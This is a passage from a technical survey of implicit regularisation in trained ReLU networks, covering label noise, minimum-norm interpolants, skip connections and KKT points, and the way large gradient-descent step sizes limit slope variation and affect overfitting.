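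among all weights with zero training error. Here $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$ lists the derivatives of the output at $x_i$ with respect to every weight and bias.

For a ReLU network with one input, this quantity leads to a weighted slope variation. A right-active unit contributes $(wx_i+b)^2+v^2(1+x_i^2)$ at each data point to the right of its knot. By the same rescaling as for weight decay, the smallest contribution of a slope change $\delta$ at $t$ is

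$$\frac{2|\delta|}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{x_i>t}(x_i-t)^2\;\sum_{x_i>t}(1+x_i^2)} .$$

A bend has a larger penalty when many distant data points lie on its active side. A linear term lets the network use left-active units where their penalty is smaller.

The general theorem requires a smooth model, so for ReLU networks with a constant and a linear unit, Blanc and colleagues set the derivative at the kink to zero. They prove that a local minimiser can't switch between convex and concave more often than the data require. Hanin identifies the favoured functions with the minimum-norm interpolants, but limiting the switches doesn't by itself guarantee minimum norm. For example, one function through our five points has slope 0 up to $x=1$, 1 up to $x=2.5$, 3 up to $x=3$, and 0 after that. It switches from convex to concave only once, as the data require, but its slope variation is 6, while the minimum is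 4.

In an experiment with 12 data points, ordinary training from five random starts gave five different interpolants, while ten runs with label noise gave similar, simple ones. In another run with label noise, the network first fit the data, and then the length of its graph fell to about 4.3 over a much longer time. Without noise, the length stayed at about 5.2.

### No exact norm for the square loss

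Without label noise or a penalty, there may be no quantity besides the loss that training minimises. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, study a single unit $\max(0,w\cdot x)$ with several inputs, no bias and no output weight. Gradient flow starts from $w=0$, with the convention that the ReLU has a positive derivative at zero. They consider any function $\mathcal R(w)$ such that, whenever training reaches zero error, the weights it reaches have the smallest $\mathcal R$ among all zero-error weights. They prove that such a function must be constant except possibly at $w=0$, so it cannot explain why training reaches one nonzero solution rather than another.

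In one of their examples, the inputs $(3,-1,0)$, $(4,2,0)$ and $(0,\gamma,\gamma)$ have outputs 16, 18 and 0. Every $w=(5,-1,s)$ with $s\le0$ fits them exactly, and $s=0$ gives the smallest norm. For $\gamma>0$, the unit is initially active on the third input, and training pushes $s$ below zero. Once the unit becomes inactive there, nothing pushes $s$ back. For $\gamma=5$, training ends with $s$ between $-0.22$ and $-0.20$, although the minimum-norm solution doesn't depend on $\gamma$.

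The excess norm in this example is only about 0.1 per cent. Vardi and Shamir also prove that whenever such a unit reaches zero error, its norm is at most twice the minimum, which is enough for standard generalisation bounds. Their results therefore rule out an exact rule, but not an approximate preference for small weights. When they add a trainable output weight, the only property any $\mathcal R$ can capture is the balance between the two layers. This result also rules out any universal rule for larger two-layer networks that reduces to "small norm" when there is one hidden unit.

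### Noisy training with weight decay

Explicit weight decay weakens the influence of the initial weights. If the penalty includes the biases, each unit's imbalance $v^2-w^2-b^2$ shrinks like $e^{-2\lambda\tau}$ instead of staying constant. A network that starts in the kernel regime therefore leaves it eventually, though slowly when $\lambda$ is small.

Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, study such networks with one input, trained by stochastic gradient descent with a little noise added to every update. In the limit of infinite width, small steps and long training, the distribution of the weights approaches the unique minimiser of the training error plus the penalty plus an entropy term for the noise. As the noise goes to zero, the network's function becomes piecewise linear, with at most three knots between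 neighbouring training inputs. The proof uses a smoothed and truncated version of the ReLU.

The reason for this limit resembles Mammen and van de Geer's condition for a useful bend. With penalised biases, a knot can appear only where

$$\Big|\sum_{\text{active } i} r_i\,(x_i-t)\Big|$$

reaches a multiple of $\lambda\sqrt{1+t^2}$. Between two inputs, the sum is a straight line in $t$. A line that stays below the curve $\sqrt{1+t^2}$ can touch it at only one point inside the interval. There is one such line for right-active units and another for left-active ones. Checking the possible combinations, Shevchenko and colleagues find that three knots can occur only if two of them are at the data points and the third is between them.

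Their example of a knot between data points has two observations, $(-10,2)$ and $(10,2)$. The trained network approaches $|x|/5$, which has a knot at zero, rather than the constant 2, because their network has no free constant. Producing the constant 2 from penalised units requires a norm of 2, while $|x|/5$ requires only 0.4. With a free constant, as in most of the earlier theorems, the constant 2 would have zero norm. The example therefore doesn't show that training generally produces unnecessary knots.

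### From small penalties to minimum-norm interpolants

Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, ask what happens as the penalty goes to zero while the network and the dataset grow. The data are exact values of a target with finite norm at $n$ random inputs, and the network has $m$ units and unpenalised biases. They require

$$\lambda\to0,\qquad \lambda m\to\infty,\qquad \frac{\lambda\sqrt n}{\log n}\to\infty .$$

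Under these conditions, the optimal networks approach minimum-norm functions that agree with the target wherever there are data. The result also describes the networks in regions without data, which matters if the inputs shift after training. For example, if the target is $|x|$ and all inputs lie outside $[-1,1]$, every convex function that equals $|x|$ outside that interval has the same norm, so different sequences of networks can approach different functions.

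The condition on $\lambda$ is strict. With a million observations, $\log(n)/\sqrt n$ is about 0.014, while the $n^{-4/5}$ scaling for one-input regression gives about 0.000016. Park and colleagues also show that, for a fixed dataset, $\lambda m\to\infty$ is enough.

Their theorem covers networks whose penalised error is close enough to the minimum, but it does not show that gradient descent reaches such networks. Park and colleagues point out that nobody had an analogue of Chizat and Bach's theorem for regression with neural networks. They therefore suggest testing optimisers on problems with known minimum-norm solutions. In one such problem, the function must be 1 at the origin and 0 outside the unit ball. When the number of inputs is odd and at least three, all of the problem's minimum-norm solutions have the same average over rotations.

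### When a skip connection removes the bad stopping points

Drabik and colleagues prove a much stronger result for classification with one input. They study KKT points, where no small change in the weights lowers the norm to first order while keeping every training example on the correct side of its margin. In a network with a free skip connection, every KKT point is a global minimum. This holds at every width for which a KKT point exists, whether or not the penalty includes the biases. The data must meet the same conditions as in their description of the minimisers, including at least three label switches.

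Without the skip connection, the result fails. With labels $+1,-1,+1,-1$ at $-2,-1,1,2$, the minimum norm is 6, but some networks with norms of 7 and 11 are also KKT points. These networks have unnecessary bends near the ends of the data. Removing such a bend gradually may require reversing the direction in which a unit is active, which adds a straight line to the function. A skip connection can cancel that line without increasing the norm, so the network can move gradually to a smaller norm.

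A similar theorem covers the logistic loss with a sufficiently small weight penalty. With a skip connection, every stationary point that classifies all the training data correctly is a global minimum. The dead network from the previous section doesn't contradict this, because it computes a straight line, which can't correctly classify data with three label switches. In regression, the dead network is still a local minimum, so the theorem does not carry over unchanged.

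Drabik and colleagues trained networks with Adam, an adaptive method like AdaGrad, from 60 random starts per setting, and computed the true minimum separately. Among the runs that classified all the data correctly, networks with skip connections consistently came close to the minimum. Without skip connections, the best runs reached it, but the average and worst runs usually ended well above it.

The theorem does not quite settle training without a penalty. For networks without a skip connection, Lyu and Li proved in 2019 that gradient flow on the logistic loss converges in direction to a KKT point, which may not be the global minimum. Adding a skip connection makes every KKT point a global minimum, but it breaks the scaling property their proof depends on.

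### Large steps as a hidden penalty

So far, the theory has mostly treated gradient descent as a continuous flow. Real training takes steps of a finite size $\eta$, and the step size alone can limit the slope variation. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $h>2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. Gradient descent can therefore settle at a minimum only if the largest curvature of the training error there is at most $2/\eta$.

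In 2021, Mulayoff and colleagues translated this condition into a bound on the function. If a one-input network with a trainable constant is trained on the loss $\frac1{2n}\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ and fits the data exactly, the curvature of the loss along a unit vector $u$ is the average of $(u\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_i))^2$ over the data. This is at least $(u\cdot\bar g)^2$, where $\bar g$ is the average of the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$. Choosing $u$ along $\bar g$ shows that the largest curvature is at least $\|\bar g\|^2$.

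The constant contributes 1 to $\|\bar g\|^2$. For a right-active unit with a knot at $t$, let $q$ be the fraction of inputs to the right of $t$, $\mu$ their mean, and $\mu-t$ their mean distance from the knot. The unit contributes

$$w^2q^2(\mu-t)^2+v^2q^2(1+\mu^2)\;\ge\;2|v||w|\;q^2(\mu-t)\sqrt{1+\mu^2} .$$

Left-active units have the mirror-image weight, with the inputs to the left of $t$. If $g(t)$ is the smaller of the two weights, then $2/\eta\ge1+2\int g|f''|$, or

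$$\int g(x)\,|f''(x)|\,dx\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12 .$$

A larger step size therefore forces a smaller weighted slope variation, without any explicit penalty. The inequality only excludes functions that bend too much where $g$ is large, and does not single out the minimum-norm interpolant.

The weight drops sharply towards the edges of the data. For many inputs spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, it is about 0.14 at the centre, 0.02 at $x=0.5$ and 0.00017 at $x=0.9$. With $\eta=0.1$, the right-hand side is 9.5, so a single bend can change the slope by at most 68 at the centre and about 55,000 at $x=0.9$.

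### Large steps and noisy data

With one input, this bound prevents gradient descent with a fixed step size from fitting noise exactly when the dataset is large. Interpolating Gaussian noise on an even grid over $[0,1]$ requires slope variation of about $1.95\,\sigma n^2$, as found earlier. This variation is spread evenly over the interval, where the average weight is about 0.018, so the weighted slope variation is about $0.035\,\sigma n^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$, an interpolant can be stable only if $\eta$ is below about 0.028 at 100 observations and about 0.00029 at 1,000.

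Qiao and colleagues extended the analysis in 2024 to stable minima that do not fit the data exactly, where the residuals add another term to the curvature. They obtained the optimal rate of $n^{-4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, inside the range of the data. This guarantee also requires the network to fit the data about as well as the true function does, since even a constant function can be stable. Near the edges of the range, the weight is small, so errors can be large.

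Several inputs can remove this protection altogether. Suppose the inputs are distinct points on the surface of a unit ball in at least two dimensions. For each point, we can choose a hyperplane that separates it from all the others, and a unit that is active only at that point and produces its label $y_j$. With balanced weights, the largest curvature of the training error is at most

$$1+\frac{2\sqrt2}{n}\max_j|y_j| .$$

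For 1,000 labels between $-1$ and $1$, this is less than 1.003. The network can therefore fit arbitrary labels and remain stable at any step size up to about 1.99, so large steps do not stop it from memorising noise.

Data points spread throughout a ball are a less extreme case. A cap of small depth $h$ contains a fraction of the ball proportional to $h^{(d+1)/2}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and the weight for a unit active only on that cap is proportional to $h^{d+2}$. At $h=0.1$, $h^{d+2}$ is $10^{-3}$ for $d=1$ and $10^{-12}$ for $d=10$. Liang and colleagues proved in 2025 that stable minima still generalise in this setting, but that the guaranteed rate necessarily worsens exponentially with $d$. Networks with a bounded norm avoid this, because the norm includes a unit's weights even if the unit is active on very few data points.

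In October 2025, Liang and other co-authors showed that the geometry of the data matters more than the number of inputs. If the data lie in a few low-dimensional balls, the rate depends on the dimension of those balls. The rate gets worse if the data concentrate near the surface of a sphere, because units can more easily isolate individual points there.

Qiao and Wang proved in December 2025 that arbitrarily flat classifiers can overfit under the logistic loss, even with one input. The second derivative of this loss is only about 0.000045 at a margin of 10, so scaling up the weights of any classifier that separates the training data eventually makes the training loss almost flat. Qiao and Wang also proved nearly optimal error bounds for flat solutions, but only between the leftmost and rightmost regions where the predicted label is uncertain.
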